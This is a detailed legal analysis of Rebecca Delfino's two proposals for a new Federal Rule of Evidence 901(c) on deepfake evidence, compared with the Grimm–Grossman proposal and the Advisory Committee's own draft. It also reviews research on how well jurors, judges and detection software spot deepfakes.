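# Rebecca Delfino's Proposals on Deepfake Evidence and the Federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules

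## How federal courts authenticate evidence, and how Delfino took part in the rulemaking

Rebecca Delfino, a professor of law and associate dean at LMU Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, has twice proposed an addition to the Federal Rules of Evidence to deal with deepfakes. These rules govern which evidence federal courts in the United States may admit. A deepfake is audio, video, an image or other material that someone has fabricated or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that it passes as genuine. When one side in a case calls an exhibit a deepfake, the jury usually decides under the present rules whether that is true. Delfino wants the judge to decide instead. The Judicial Conference's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (the Committee), which drafts changes to the rules, has adopted neither version of her proposal. Its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for May 7 describes a deepfake rule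 that the Committee itself had prepared but not approved.

Delfino's first proposal, from 2023 (the Original Proposal), covered all audiovisual evidence. Her second, from February 2025 (the Revised Proposal), applies only after a party has supported a claim that generative AI (AI that produces new content) fabricated the item. Each would add a new Rule 901(c).

### The rules as they stand

Authentication means showing that an item of evidence is what the party offering it, the proponent, says it is. The party that says the item is fake is the challenger, called the "opponent" in the Committee's papers. Rule 901(a) requires the proponent to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" of authenticity. Under this low test, called the sufficiency standard, the proponent only has to convince the judge that a reasonable jury could find the item authentic.

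Rule 901(b) gives examples of sufficient proof of authenticity. Daniel Capra, who teaches at Fordham Law School and researches and drafts for the Committee as its Reporter, identifies the examples that matter most for digital material in *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2024). A witness with personal knowledge can vouch for the item. An expert or the jury can compare it with a specimen already known to be authentic. The proponent can point to its contents, appearance and circumstances, or describe the system that produced it and show that the system gives accurate results. Someone who has heard a person's voice before can identify it on a recording. A proponent may use one of these methods or combine several, and once the proof is sufficient, the jury resolves any remaining doubt. Rule 902 treats certain items, such as newspapers, as self-authenticating.

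Suppose a woman sues her former business partner and offers a voicemail in which he threatens her. He says he never left it. Her sister testifies that she has talked to him on the phone for years and that the voice is his. The judge lets the jury hear the recording if a reasonable juror could believe the sister, even if the judge does not. The partner can then testify that he was on a plane at the time of the call, or call an audio expert, and the jury decides whether the voicemail is genuine.

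Little proof can be enough to authenticate evidence. In *United States v. Barnes* (2015), a federal appeals court accepted Facebook and text messages as the work of a quadriplegic defendant. The woman who received them had seen him use Facebook, recognized his account and thought the messages matched the way he communicated. She was not certain that he had written them, but the court held that she did not need to be.

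This division of labor comes from Rule 104. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides the preliminary questions that determine admissibility, such as whether a witness is qualified or a privilege applies. The judge uses the preponderance standard, meaning more likely than not. The Supreme Court supplied that standard, which the text of Rule 104(a) does not state, in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) by Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in New York and the Committee's chair.

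Rule 104(b) covers evidence that is relevant only if some further fact is true, and authenticity is one such fact. The voicemail is an example, since the threat proves nothing against the partner unless he made it. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the judge decides only whether the jury could reasonably find the fact by a preponderance of the evidence, and the jury makes the actual finding.

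The difference can decide whether a jury hears a recording. Suppose a judge has listened to both sides about the voicemail and thinks it somewhat more likely than not that a computer made it. Rule 104(b) would still require the judge to let the jury hear it if a reasonable juror could side with the sister, while Rule 104(a) would require the judge to keep it out. Under Rule 104(a), the judge is bound only by the evidence rules on privilege, and so can also consider hearsay, whereas under Rule 104(b) the proof of authenticity must itself be admissible, because the question is what the jury could conclude from the material it will hear.

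Furman reports that in May 2026 the Committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on proposed amendments to Rule 104. They would write the preponderance standard into Rule 104(a) and replace the language of Rule 104(b) with a single reasonableness test for all questions of relevance. Rule 901(a) would keep its current wording and therefore its sufficiency standard.

According to Capra, the bar is low because a juror who decides an item is not authentic will disregard it, so admitting it does no real damage. On this view, Rule 901 mainly saves the jury from wasting time on items that are plainly not what the proponent claims. The reasoning is sound as long as jurors can tell whether an item is authentic.

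### Fakes believed and recordings doubted

If somebody made the voicemail with voice-cloning software, the sister is honest but mistaken. Her testimony still satisfies the rule, and the jury hears a convincing imitation against which it has little protection. Delfino (2025), in *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0*, finds the same weakness in other methods that Rule 901(b) allows. An eyewitness may not notice a manipulation. A forger can alter metadata, the information stored with a file about its origin. An expert's comparison is of limited use when the imitation is nearly indistinguishable from the original.

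Software offers only partial help against deepfakes. According to Capra, the makers of deepfakes can use each new detection program to train better fakes, and he cites newspaper tests from 2023 in which no detector was right every time. Other software seals a recording when it is made, so that later tampering can be detected. This seems to answer a challenge to footage that a careful party recorded for itself, but it does not help with an old voicemail or a clip that someone downloaded from the internet.

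The opposite danger is that jurors disbelieve genuine evidence. If the partner did leave the threat, he can still say that a machine made it, and a jury that has read about voice cloning may wonder whether he is right. The advantage a party gains by calling genuine evidence fake, because people know that deepfakes exist, is called the liar's dividend. The Reporter's memorandum in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Agenda for Committee Meeting* (2023) describes a related worry, a "reverse CSI effect," in which jurors come to expect sophisticated technical proof that a video is real and hold its absence against the party offering the video. If every challenger claims that a video is a deepfake, courts could also face an authenticity hearing over virtually every video.

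Courts already have some ways to deal with unsupported claims that evidence is fake. In *United States v. Safavian* (2006), a federal trial court refused to exclude electronic records based only on an allegation that someone might have fabricated them. A Colorado appeals court took a similar approach to recordings in 2019, applying closer scrutiny when a claim of falsification is plausible but not when falsification is merely possible.

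Judges can also restrain lawyers who appeal to a general suspicion that evidence is fake. The note to the Committee's unadopted draft, reproduced in Furman's report, relies on two cases. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a courtroom demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked, because the defense had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after defense counsel had told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured."

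Those powers cover what lawyers say and show, but not the suspicion a juror already has before the trial. Capra calls it "a mystery" how a rule of evidence could deal with such suspicion.

The two dangers are hard to address together. A stricter test for admission keeps out more fakes, but it can also enlarge the liar's dividend, because a false accusation helps the challenger more if it puts a heavier burden on the proponent. A looser test has the reverse effect. The proposals for a new rule therefore differ on how much support a challenger must offer before the court takes the accusation seriously, and on who then makes the final decision. Delfino would have the judge make it, in an attempt to address both dangers with one change.

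### How a rule changes

The Reporter studies a proposal and the Committee debates it, often over several meetings. If the Committee wants to proceed, it asks the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (the Standing Committee) to publish a draft. The public then has from August to February to comment. The Committee reconsiders the draft after reading the comments and votes again. The draft then needs the approval of the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference (the federal courts' policymaking body) and the Supreme Court. The Court sends the amendment to Congress by May 1, and it takes effect on December 1 unless Congress intervenes.

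Capra says the whole process takes at least three years, and a recent amendment fits that estimate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of October 27, 2023* (2023) show that the Committee discussed allowing wider use of witnesses' earlier inconsistent statements on the same day that it heard a presentation on deepfakes. According to the Committee's *Minutes of the Meeting of May 2, 2025* (2025), the comment period on that amendment closed in February 2025 with eight comments, overwhelmingly favorable. The Committee then approved it by eight votes to one. It was due to take effect on December 1, 2026, a little over three years after the 2023 discussion, even though it had met almost no resistance.

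A proposed rule that meets resistance takes longer to adopt. In August 2025 the judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which covers AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. The comments were mixed. The Committee rewrote the draft in May 2026 and said the new version would need a second round of comment.

Slow rulemaking is a serious handicap when the technology changes every few months. In 2014 the Committee considered special authentication rules for email and social media and decided against them, partly because the rules might be obsolete by the time they took effect. Capra called this "the MySpace problem," after the social network that had faded by then. But slowness can also be a reason to begin drafting early. Delfino, who has stressed the harm of delay, predicted in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that judges would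 get no new tools from the judiciary for at least three to five years.

### Delfino's part in the process

Delfino's documented contribution is in writing, beginning with *Deepfakes on Trial*, the 2023 *Hastings Law Journal* article that contains the Original Proposal. Capra discussed the proposal in his memorandum for the Committee's October 2023 meeting. He set out her draft rule in full, before the two other proposals he considered, and explained how it would work at trial. (The memorandum is dated October 1, 2021, but the year is evidently a misprint for 2023, because the text describes the coming meeting and cites work from 2023.)

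The Reporter was not persuaded. His main complaint was that the rule covered every kind of audiovisual evidence, including ordinary video of the kind courts had handled for about a century. He suggested that the rule "could productively be cut in half," with the judge applying the preponderance standard and the jury still free to reach its own view. He reused most of the memorandum in his 2024 essay, which Delfino cites in her 2025 paper. That paper moves toward his position on scope by limiting her rule to cases of suspected generative AI, but it still gives the judge the final say.

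The Committee invited Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman, who had written a rival proposal, to speak about deepfakes at its October 2023 meeting in Minneapolis. Grimm is a retired federal judge who directs a judicial institute at Duke University, and Grossman is a lawyer and computer science professor at the University of Waterloo. The minutes list both as present in person and do not list Delfino as attending, either in person or by video. After the presentations, the members agreed unanimously to hold a full-day seminar on deepfakes and machine-generated evidence in the fall of 2024.

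Delfino's second intervention was a formal submission. Her paper with the Revised Proposal is dated February 15, 2025, and the judiciary posted it that April as Rules Suggestion 25-EV-A. At the meeting of May 2, 2025, the chair directed members to her proposal and noted that the Reporter, Capra, preferred her term "generative AI" to the wording in the Committee's own draft. Capra agreed, explaining that generative AI is the technology that can create deepfakes, and he had already changed the draft to use her term. The term remained in the working draft of May 2026 and, though a small change, is Delfino's clearest influence on the Committee's text.

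She does not appear on the attendance list for that May 2025 meeting, or on the list for May 7, 2026, where the only outsiders named are invited guests. She was not a witness at the Committee's *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and New Rule 707* (2026) on January 15, or at the second hearing that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held on January 29, but neither hearing concerned a deepfake rule. These lists do not cover every meeting at which the Committee discussed deepfakes, so they cannot prove that she never attended one. *AI Is Coming, But the Rules Aren't Ready*, an article in Georgetown's law and technology review, describes her proposal as "brought before the Committee," which would be true even if she only submitted it in writing.

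Delfino told Law360 that the Committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand" after discussing it at an October hearing. That may be a fair description of the members' debate, since the minutes of the discussion that followed the October 2023 presentations record praise for Grimm and Grossman but never mention her. It fits less well with the Reporter's memorandum, in which the Reporter worked through her rule step by step and proposed a way to save part of it.

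## Delfino's case for letting the judge decide

### The Original Proposal

The two-sentence rule Delfino drafted in 2023 would require the proponent of "audiovisual evidence" to produce evidence that the item is what the proponent claims, using the methods listed in Rule 901(b). The court would then "decide any question about whether the evidence is admissible." According to Delfino in *Deepfakes on Trial*, this would move authenticity from Rule 104(b) to Rule 104(a), so that the judge alone would decide it.

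In the voicemail case, the judge would hold a hearing before trial. The plaintiff could bring her sister, the phone company's records and an audio expert, and Delfino expected courts to consider all the proof together. If the judge found the voicemail genuine, the jury would hear it along with an instruction to accept it as authentic. Jurors would have to accept that the partner made the threat, though they could still decide whether he meant it. The judge would also order the lawyers not to argue that the recording was a deepfake. Courts can already stop a lawyer from making that accusation without a basis. Delfino's order would also apply to a lawyer who had some evidence of fakery but lost the hearing.

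The judge's ruling protects the jury from fakes, but the proposal relies on the two companion measures, the instruction and the order to counsel, to deal with the liar's dividend. Neither measure appears in the wording of the rule. A judge who followed only that wording could admit the voicemail and let the two sides argue over it in front of the jury, much as they do now.

The wording also doesn't specify how sure the judge must be. Capra pointed out that it never mentions Rule 104(a), and that the methods it borrows from Rule 901(b) are subject to the lower sufficiency standard. He wanted the words "more likely than not" in the text because of what had happened with Rule 702. A 2000 amendment to that rule added reliability requirements for expert testimony without specifying the standard of proof. Many courts then treated those requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, and it took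 another amendment, in 2023, to correct them.

### The Revised Proposal, step by step

Under the February 2025 version, the special procedure starts only if the challenger, here the partner, presents evidence "sufficient to support a factual finding" that generative AI manipulated or fabricated the voicemail, in whole or in part. This applies the sufficiency standard in reverse, since he must show that a reasonable jury could find the recording fake. Delfino intends this step to deter frivolous challenges and writes that a challenger must bring expert testimony, forensic evidence or the results of AI-detection software.

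The rule is looser than her explanation, because it does not specify any type of evidence. A judge might accept the partner's boarding pass together with proof that the plaintiff had bought voice-cloning software the week before. The boarding pass alone would probably not be enough. It suggests that somebody else left the message, but that person could have been a good mimic.

If the challenge fails, the ordinary rules apply. If it succeeds, the plaintiff has to authenticate the voicemail under Rule 901(b), as she would have had to anyway, and also "provide additional proof establishing its reliability." Delfino suggests forensic analysis, expert testimony or digital verification. The judge then rules on admissibility under Rule 104(a). The text now names that rule, as Capra had said the earlier version should.

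Delfino would require proof of reliability as well as authenticity. She argues that a perfect forgery could pass under Rule 901(b) based on its appearance and contents, or because someone honestly testifies that it matches what they saw. She compares the extra requirement to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court made judges check the reliability of expert testimony. The comparison is loose, because a real expert can be wrong, which makes reliability a separate question from identity. If the partner really left the voicemail, it is hard to see what else the plaintiff should have to prove about it. Delfino's forgery example shows that courts may accept weak proof of authenticity, and a higher standard of proof would address that without a second requirement.

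The Revised Proposal also leaves open how much additional proof is enough. A phone company's log of the call may do, or the plaintiff may need an expert. Rule 104(a) normally carries the preponderance standard, but the text does not make clear whether the judge applies it to authenticity, reliability or both. Delfino's paper makes this harder to answer because she treats the preponderance test as only part of the inquiry, and adds that the judge should ask if the item is "so unreliable that no reasonable jury should consider it." One judge could read the rule as excluding only evidence of that kind, which would be close to the present sufficiency standard, while another could read it as requiring both a preponderance and an independent expert.

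Delfino narrowed the scope because the Original Proposal would have covered much video that nobody suspected of being fake. She chose "generative artificial intelligence" over broader terms in rival drafts, which could cover software that sharpens security footage, amplifies a voice or transcribes speech. She argues that these tools work from a real recording and that a party should not face a special hearing for using them. She adds that regulators in the European Union and the United States already treat generative AI as a distinct category.

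This is an improvement, though the boundary will sometimes be unclear. If a sharpening program fills in a blurred face with estimated detail, it has arguably generated something new. The rule also doesn't cover a forger who splices two real voicemails together with ordinary editing software, even if the result is just as misleading. The Revised Proposal is broader than its predecessor in one respect, because it covers "computer-generated or other electronic evidence," which includes emails and documents as well as sound and pictures.

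### Who pays for the proof

Both sides may need experts, and experts are expensive. Delfino addresses this problem in *Pay-to-Play*, a 2025 *Seton Hall Law Review* article. She summarizes its argument in the paper containing the Revised Proposal, writing that parties without money may be unable to expose a fake or defend a genuine recording, and that courts have no meaningful way to shift the cost. Law360's *As Deepfakes Rise, Prof Says Expert Fee Rules Must Change* singles out expert witness fees as a barrier.

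Delfino argues that the Revised Proposal would spread these costs more fairly, because the proponent of disputed evidence would have to establish that it is authentic and reliable. That is plausible when the proponent is the richer party, such as a company offering a doctored recording against a former employee. Even then, the employee must first make the initial showing needed to challenge the recording, and if that takes an expert, the employee has to pay for one before the company has to prove the recording is authentic.

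The rule works against the poorer party when that party is the proponent. The woman with the voicemail may have only her phone and her sister to support her. If her former partner pays for an expert report, she has to find the money for another. Delfino says the proponent is "best positioned" to establish reliability. This is true of a shop that runs its own security cameras, but much less so of someone who received a voicemail or found a clip online.

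Delfino says that changes to the evidence rules and to litigation costs complement each other, which seems right. The Revised Proposal can shift the expense from one party to the other, but it does not help a party that cannot afford it.

### Are judges better at spotting fakes?

Delfino's main reason for preferring the judge is that jurors are bad at detecting deepfakes. The experiment she relied on most in 2023 was by Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, reported in *Fooled twice* (2021). They recruited 210 people online, most of them British, and showed each person 16 clips of about ten seconds. Participants knew that half of the clips were deepfakes. One group first read a warning about the harm deepfakes can do, another could win three pounds for accuracy, and a control group got neither. Participants could not reliably identify the fakes, and neither the warning nor the money helped. They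 also overestimated their ability.

The participants mistook fakes for real videos more often than the reverse. This supports Delfino's fear that a jury will believe a fake. It gives less support to her other fear, that jurors will doubt everything, because the participants tended to believe the clips even after hearing that half were fake.

Delfino writes in her 2025 paper that the participants failed "even after being trained in detection techniques," but they had received no such training. This mistake matters because much of her case for letting judges decide depends on training being effective.

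Delfino draws on Birrer and Just's 2024 review, *What we know and don’t know about deepfakes*. By her account, it covered 22 experiments in which people identified deepfakes with an average accuracy of 63.3%. Telling people about common flaws in deepfakes made no difference, and immediate feedback helped only a little. Software improved the results, but people sometimes followed it when it was wrong. A detailed walkthrough of examples worked best. Delfino argues that a trial has no time for such training, whereas a judge could take it once and use it in many cases. Birrer and Just are less worried about deepfakes than this use of their work might suggest, and write that many concerns stem from "alarmism rather than well-founded evidence."

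Accuracy also varies widely around the 63.3% average. One experiment cited in *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception* found 24% accuracy on high-quality deepfakes and 71% on poorer ones. In the video studies collected in *Is this real* (2026), accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%.

More recent experiments give little reason to trust jurors to spot fake photographs. In *Can You Trust What You See*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) used the kinds of pictures found in ordinary civil disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They paired 200 real photographs with 1,200 imitations from six image generators. Their 136 lay participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% and 51.0% of the time on images from the two best generators, which is no better than guessing. Four general-purpose AI models never called a real photograph fake, but they missed most of the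 harder fakes, catching on average just 5.9% of those from one generator.

Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes a University of Florida study in which about 2,200 people did no better than chance at spotting deepfakes among still pictures of faces, while two specialized detection programs were right about 97% and 79% of the time. The University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026) reports that people beat the programs on videos of faces.

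None of this shows that judges would detect deepfakes better than jurors, and no published experiment appears to have compared the two. In 2023 Delfino acknowledged that nobody had published a study of judges' ability to detect them, and wrote that the judiciary "may fare no better than juries." Two years later she wrote that new research "confirms" that judges are better suited to the task, but that word is too strong, because the research she describes is about ordinary people and how training affects them.

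She also cites studies of judges on other tasks. In a 2007 article, Valerie Hans, who studies juries at Cornell, compared how judges and mock jurors responded to a fallacious argument that certain DNA evidence was irrelevant. The argument was accepted by 15% of the judges and 49% of the mock jurors. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges in 2001, with more mixed results. The judges were just as prone as lay people to let an arbitrary number sway an estimate, to see past events as more predictable than they were, and to overrate themselves. They were less swayed by how a choice was worded and less likely to judge probability by resemblance alone.

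Other work by the same three researchers suggests that judges can sometimes ignore what they are supposed to ignore. In a 2011 study of 900 judges, knowing how a search had turned out generally did not affect rulings on whether the police had probable cause. But Delfino's 2025 paper cites their 2005 article on inadmissible information in one footnote to show that such information generally did not influence judges in certain contexts, and in another to show that even judges struggle to disregard it.

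Hans (2025) has since warned, in *Juries Judging Science*, that judges may be no better than juries at understanding scientific evidence. She cites a finding that only 7.35% of federal judges majored in science or technology. She also reports that judges and juries usually agree on the verdict, with 78% agreement in a classic study of criminal and civil trials. When Hans, Kaye and colleagues, in *Science in the jury box*, showed 480 people from a jury pool a mock trial involving DNA evidence, the participants' comprehension was "moderately good."

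Training might give judges an advantage over jurors that they do not have now, but it would have to be good and regularly updated. Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting fakes*, write that efforts to improve human detection have "proven difficult." If a useful course exists, a short version might help jurors too, and a report described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) recommends training for both judges and jurors.

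Using these experiments to choose between judge and jury has a further problem, which is that the participants just looked at a clip and guessed. A judge at a hearing would have metadata, witnesses and experts from both sides, and could take a week to decide. Lawyers could present most of the same material to a jury. The judge's practical advantages are time, experience with experts and the freedom to consider inadmissible evidence, and no detection experiment measures those.

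### Questions that judges already decide

Delfino also argues that a judge can keep a fake from the jury altogether, while jurors who decide that a video is fake have already seen it. This argument does not depend on judges being better than jurors at detecting fakes. Maura Grossman, quoted by Government Technology, says studies have shown that people tend to adjust their memories to fit a video even when they know it could be false. If so, the traditional assumption that jurors disregard an item they find inauthentic is wrong for deepfakes.

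The law already takes some questions away from jurors for this reason. Suppose an eavesdropper hears a man accused of child abuse confess to his lawyer. The prosecutor argues that attorney-client privilege does not apply, because the man knew someone else was within earshot. Any juror could decide whether a third person was there, but the judge decides it because jurors who had heard the confession would find it hard to forget. Judges likewise decide whether a confession was voluntary.

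Scientific evidence is also difficult because it is complex. The judge rules on whether the method is valid, and in one dispute over DNA the hearing lasted twelve weeks and produced about 5,000 pages of transcript. Delfino argues that deepfakes belong with the kinds of evidence that judges rule on, because they are technically complex and can prejudice a jury. She also points out that until the 1930s American judges decided every fact on which admissibility depended.

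One of her examples, evidence of other misconduct such as an attempt to bribe a witness, is weaker. Some courts have the judge decide whether the accused person did it, but Delfino acknowledges that courts disagree, and the two decisions she cites in 2023 for the practice come from Colorado and Florida. For federal courts, the Supreme Court left the question to the jury in *Huddleston*, which was itself a case about other misconduct.

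The better examples support giving the judge a stricter role in deciding what evidence to admit. They give much less support to instructing the jury that it must accept whatever the judge admits. A jury can disbelieve an expert whom the judge has allowed to testify, and Capra made this comparison when he suggested adopting only half of Delfino's idea. The nearest precedent for a binding ruling, which she mentions in a footnote, is *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), which made the meaning of the terms in a patent a question for the judge, but interpreting a legal document is very different from deciding whether a man left a voicemail.

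### Telling jurors "hands off"

In an October 2023 memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra raised a practical objection to the binding instruction. Jurors know about deepfakes and may judge a video for themselves whatever the court tells them, and they would do so without the proof of authenticity that the judge heard at the pretrial hearing. The instruction could also confuse them, because they would learn that authenticity was mainly for them to decide with telephone calls, diaries and physical objects, "but when it comes to videos --- hands off."

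Delfino replied in 2025 that judges already screen expert testimony and hearsay (statements made outside court), and that jurors do not ask why. She argued that they would be no more likely to ask why a judge had excluded obviously unreliable AI-generated evidence. If there was a risk of confusion, the judge could give an instruction. In her sample, the judge tells jurors that the court has found that certain evidence did not meet the reliability requirements and that they should not speculate about it.

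This addresses a different concern from Capra's. He was worried about the video the judge admits, which the jury watches while under orders not to question it. Jurors never see an excluded video, so they have little to be confused about. Telling them one exists could start the speculation the instruction is supposed to prevent.

It is also unclear whether the Revised Proposal still requires the jury to accept an admitted item as authentic. The rule's text provides only that the court decides admissibility. Delfino writes that the proposal keeps the "final decision" on authenticity with the court, which suggests that the jury is bound. But she also writes that judges can explain to jurors that "their role is only to ensure that evidence meets basic reliability standards," and not to determine the ultimate truth of the evidence. On the most natural reading, "their" refers to the judges, and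 the jury remains free to reject the evidence.

If the ruling binds the jury and the former business partner loses the hearing, his testimony about being on a plane no longer counts, because the jurors must accept that the voice is his. If the ruling does not bind them, he can make his case again at trial. But a partner who did leave the threat and is lying about it can do the same, and the jurors who hear him will still know that voice cloning exists.

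## How the competing drafts differ

Grimm and Grossman would also have the judge keep some suspected fakes from the jury, but the judge would not have to decide whether the voicemail is genuine. Under their Rule 901(c), the judge would weigh the recording's probative value against its prejudicial effect. Capra kept the first half of their rule and replaced the second, and the Committee based its draft on his version.

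### The Grimm–Grossman proposal

In 2023 Grimm and Grossman proposed replacing "accurate" with "valid" and "reliable" in Rule 901(b)(9), the example about systems that give accurate results. *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* (Ralph Losey, 2024) quotes Capra's explanation that a broken watch gives the accurate time twice a day but is not a reliable way to tell the time.

This change would matter when a party openly offers the output of a program, such as a facial-recognition match. It would do little about the voicemail, because the plaintiff denies that a program made it. The Committee later drafted Rule 707 to address the reliability of evidence that a party acknowledges is machine output. Furman reported in December 2025 that the members thought Rule 901(b)(9) "an odd fit for an authenticity rule" but did not want to delete it before studying how deletion would affect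 machines that Rule 707 would not cover.

Grimm and Grossman proposed a new Rule 901(c) to cover deepfakes. Panelists discussed it with the Committee on April 19, 2024, according to Law360. Under that version, the challenger first had to prove that the item was more likely than not fake. The party offering the item could still get it admitted by showing that its probative value (its power to prove something in the case) outweighed its prejudicial effect on the challenger.

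The first threshold was too high. The partner would have had to convince the judge that the voicemail was probably fake to start the inquiry, and a judge convinced of that would hardly need a second test before excluding it. Grimm and Grossman then lowered the threshold but kept the balancing test. In the later version, which Delfino quotes from an October 2024 memorandum by Capra, the challenger has to show only that a jury "reasonably could find" that AI altered or fabricated the item.

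Balancing makes most sense when nobody can tell whether a recording is real. Grimm told Law360 that even experts find this hard. A judge who has heard two credible experts disagree may only be able to say the odds are about even, and it seems arbitrary for the ruling to depend on whether the estimate is 49% or 51%. A balancing test lets the judge consider how much harm a mistake would do. A fake voicemail may do little damage if it only confirms the date of a meeting, but the damage could be severe if it contains a death threat. The jury would still decide whether an admitted recording was genuine.

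A simple formula, which is not in the rule itself, illustrates how this could work. Let *p* be the chance that the recording is genuine, *V* its value to the case if it is, and *H* the harm it would do if it is fake. A judge who weighted the value and the harm by their probabilities would admit the recording when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H*/(*V* + *H*). If the value and the harm are equal, the recording needs a more than 50% chance of being genuine, as under the preponderance standard. If the harm is twice the value, it needs a more than about 67% chance.

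Delfino objects that the balancing test "presumes authenticity." If the judge measures probative value as though the recording were genuine, a forger can make a fake seem more probative by making it more damning. Because a fake proves nothing, the judge could discount the recording's value by the chance that it is fake, but that requires estimating authenticity, which the rule doesn't tell the judge to do.

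Courts also have a poor record with a very similar test in Rule 609, which governs whether certain past convictions may be used against a defendant who testifies. Furman reports that many courts have misapplied the test by admitting convictions that were inflammatory or resembled the crime charged, and the Committee voted in May 2026 to make it stricter. The comparison is imperfect because nobody doubts that those convictions are real, but it suggests that a balancing test may keep out less evidence than its drafters expect.

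### The Committee draft

Capra's October 2024 amendment kept Grimm and Grossman's lower threshold but dropped their balancing test. Once the challenger met that threshold, the proponent would have to show the judge that the item was "more likely than not authentic." The Committee draft of May 2026, printed in Furman's report, has the same two steps, along with provisions on scope, notice and definitions.

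At the first step, the challenger must present evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. An accusation alone is not enough, but the members did not agree on how much more is needed. Furman suggested that a defendant might succeed with a sworn statement that he was not the person in a video. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find such evidence sufficient. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice on the Committee, asked how anyone could show fabrication if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra pointed to circumstantial signs, such as the device an item came from.

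A sworn denial is easy to produce, so if courts accept one, the first step will stop few challenges. Delfino's commentary calls for expert or technical proof, which would stop more, including some honest challenges by people who cannot afford an expert.

At the second step, the proponent must prove authenticity by a preponderance of the evidence. (Furman's summary mistakenly assigns this burden to the "opponent," but both the rule and its note assign it to the proponent.) Meeting one of the examples in Rule 901(b) is no longer enough. According to the draft's note, testimony from a witness with knowledge "will not ordinarily" meet the higher standard, which is stronger than the "not necessarily" in the December 2025 note. The plaintiff would therefore probably need more than her sister's testimony, but she would not have to meet a separate reliability requirement like Delfino's.

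The draft also applies to items that are self-authenticating under Rule 902. Otherwise a party could offer a fabricated newspaper page without a witness to authenticate it, and the challenger could not invoke the stricter test. Delfino's Revised Proposal overrides Rule 901(a) but does not mention Rule 902, so it is unclear whether it would cover such a page.

The challenger must give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise. The May 2025 draft had left notice to the judge's discretion, and Shapiro asked for a requirement so that deepfake claims would not interrupt trials. Another member worried that making a criminal defendant reveal his strategy could be unconstitutional. In May 2026 the members agreed on new wording that requires the notice to give "all other parties" a chance to respond, which protects a co-defendant, who is not strictly an opposing party. The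 minutes record this wording, but the draft printed in Furman's report does not include it. The notice need not be in writing. Shapiro still predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, which would leave prosecutors with the problem she had wanted to solve.

The last provision defines generative AI as a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content, including images, video, audio and text. Capra adapted this from a 2023 executive order. One member said he could not tell from the definition what it was meant to cover.

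The Committee also considered a much simpler change from two professors, who suggested that the rule say meeting an example in Rule 901(b) "may" satisfy the authenticity requirement. A judge could then exclude a suspected deepfake even when a witness vouched for it. The members rejected the idea in November 2025 because, Furman reports, it gave judges discretion without any standard for using it.

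### Four points of comparison

| Proposal | What triggers an inquiry | What the proponent must prove | Who has the last word on authenticity | Technology covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delfino's Original Proposal | No challenge needed | Authenticity, by an unstated standard | The judge | All audiovisual evidence |
| Delfino's Revised Proposal | Evidence sufficient to find fabrication | Authenticity and reliability | Unclear | Generative AI |
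| Grimm–Grossman | April 2024: proof that the item is probably fake. Later: enough for a jury reasonably to find it fake | Probative value greater than prejudicial effect | The jury, if the judge admits the item | AI of any kind (later version) |
| Committee draft | Evidence sufficient to find fabrication | Authenticity, by a preponderance | The jury, if the judge admits the item | Generative AI |

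Under the Committee draft, the judge decides only whether the evidence is admissible, and the jury makes the final decision on whether it is fake. At the May 2026 meeting, a member asked whether a challenger who had lost before the judge could still present evidence of fakery at trial. Capra said yes, and Furman compared this to a confession that the accused says the police coerced. The judge rules on whether to admit the confession, but the accused can still argue coercion to the jury. Delfino uses confessions as an example of a question for the judge, yet the full procedure for confessions looks more like the Committee draft than her Original Proposal.

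The members were less settled on which technologies the rule should cover. Capra defended limiting it to generative AI, arguing that other fakes are much easier to detect. Furman wondered whether the rule should cover every kind of fake, which would also remove the need for a definition. Capra replied that this would change settled law, including the law on social media. In *Barnes*, for instance, if the defendant had supported a claim that the messages were forged, a broader rule would have required the judge to find that he probably wrote them.

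The narrower rule requires a challenger like the partner to show both that the voicemail is fake and how someone made it. An expert's testimony might not trigger the stricter test if the expert is confident that the voicemail is fake but cannot say whether the forger used voice cloning or ordinary editing. Delfino's Revised Proposal has the same weakness.

### Delfino's wording and the Committee's

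Delfino argues for the term "generative artificial intelligence" partly by criticizing the phrase "artificial intelligence by an automated system," which she attributes to both Grimm and Grossman's proposal and Capra's amendment. Her footnotes do not support this attribution. The Grimm–Grossman text she quotes refers only to fabrication "by artificial intelligence." Capra's amendment puts "by an automated system" in square brackets after "by artificial intelligence," which suggests alternative wording rather than one continuous phrase. Her broader point still holds, because "artificial intelligence" alone is a wider term than "generative artificial intelligence."

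The May 2025 minutes connect the Committee's change to the term "generative" AI to Delfino's proposal. But she did not invent the term, and Capra had seen it elsewhere. The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) for that meeting reproduces a 2024 New York decision, *Matter of Weber*, that distinguishes generative AI from AI that only assists. The change was also gradual, since the draft in Furman's May 2025 report had "generative" in the rule, but the heading did not include the word until 2026.

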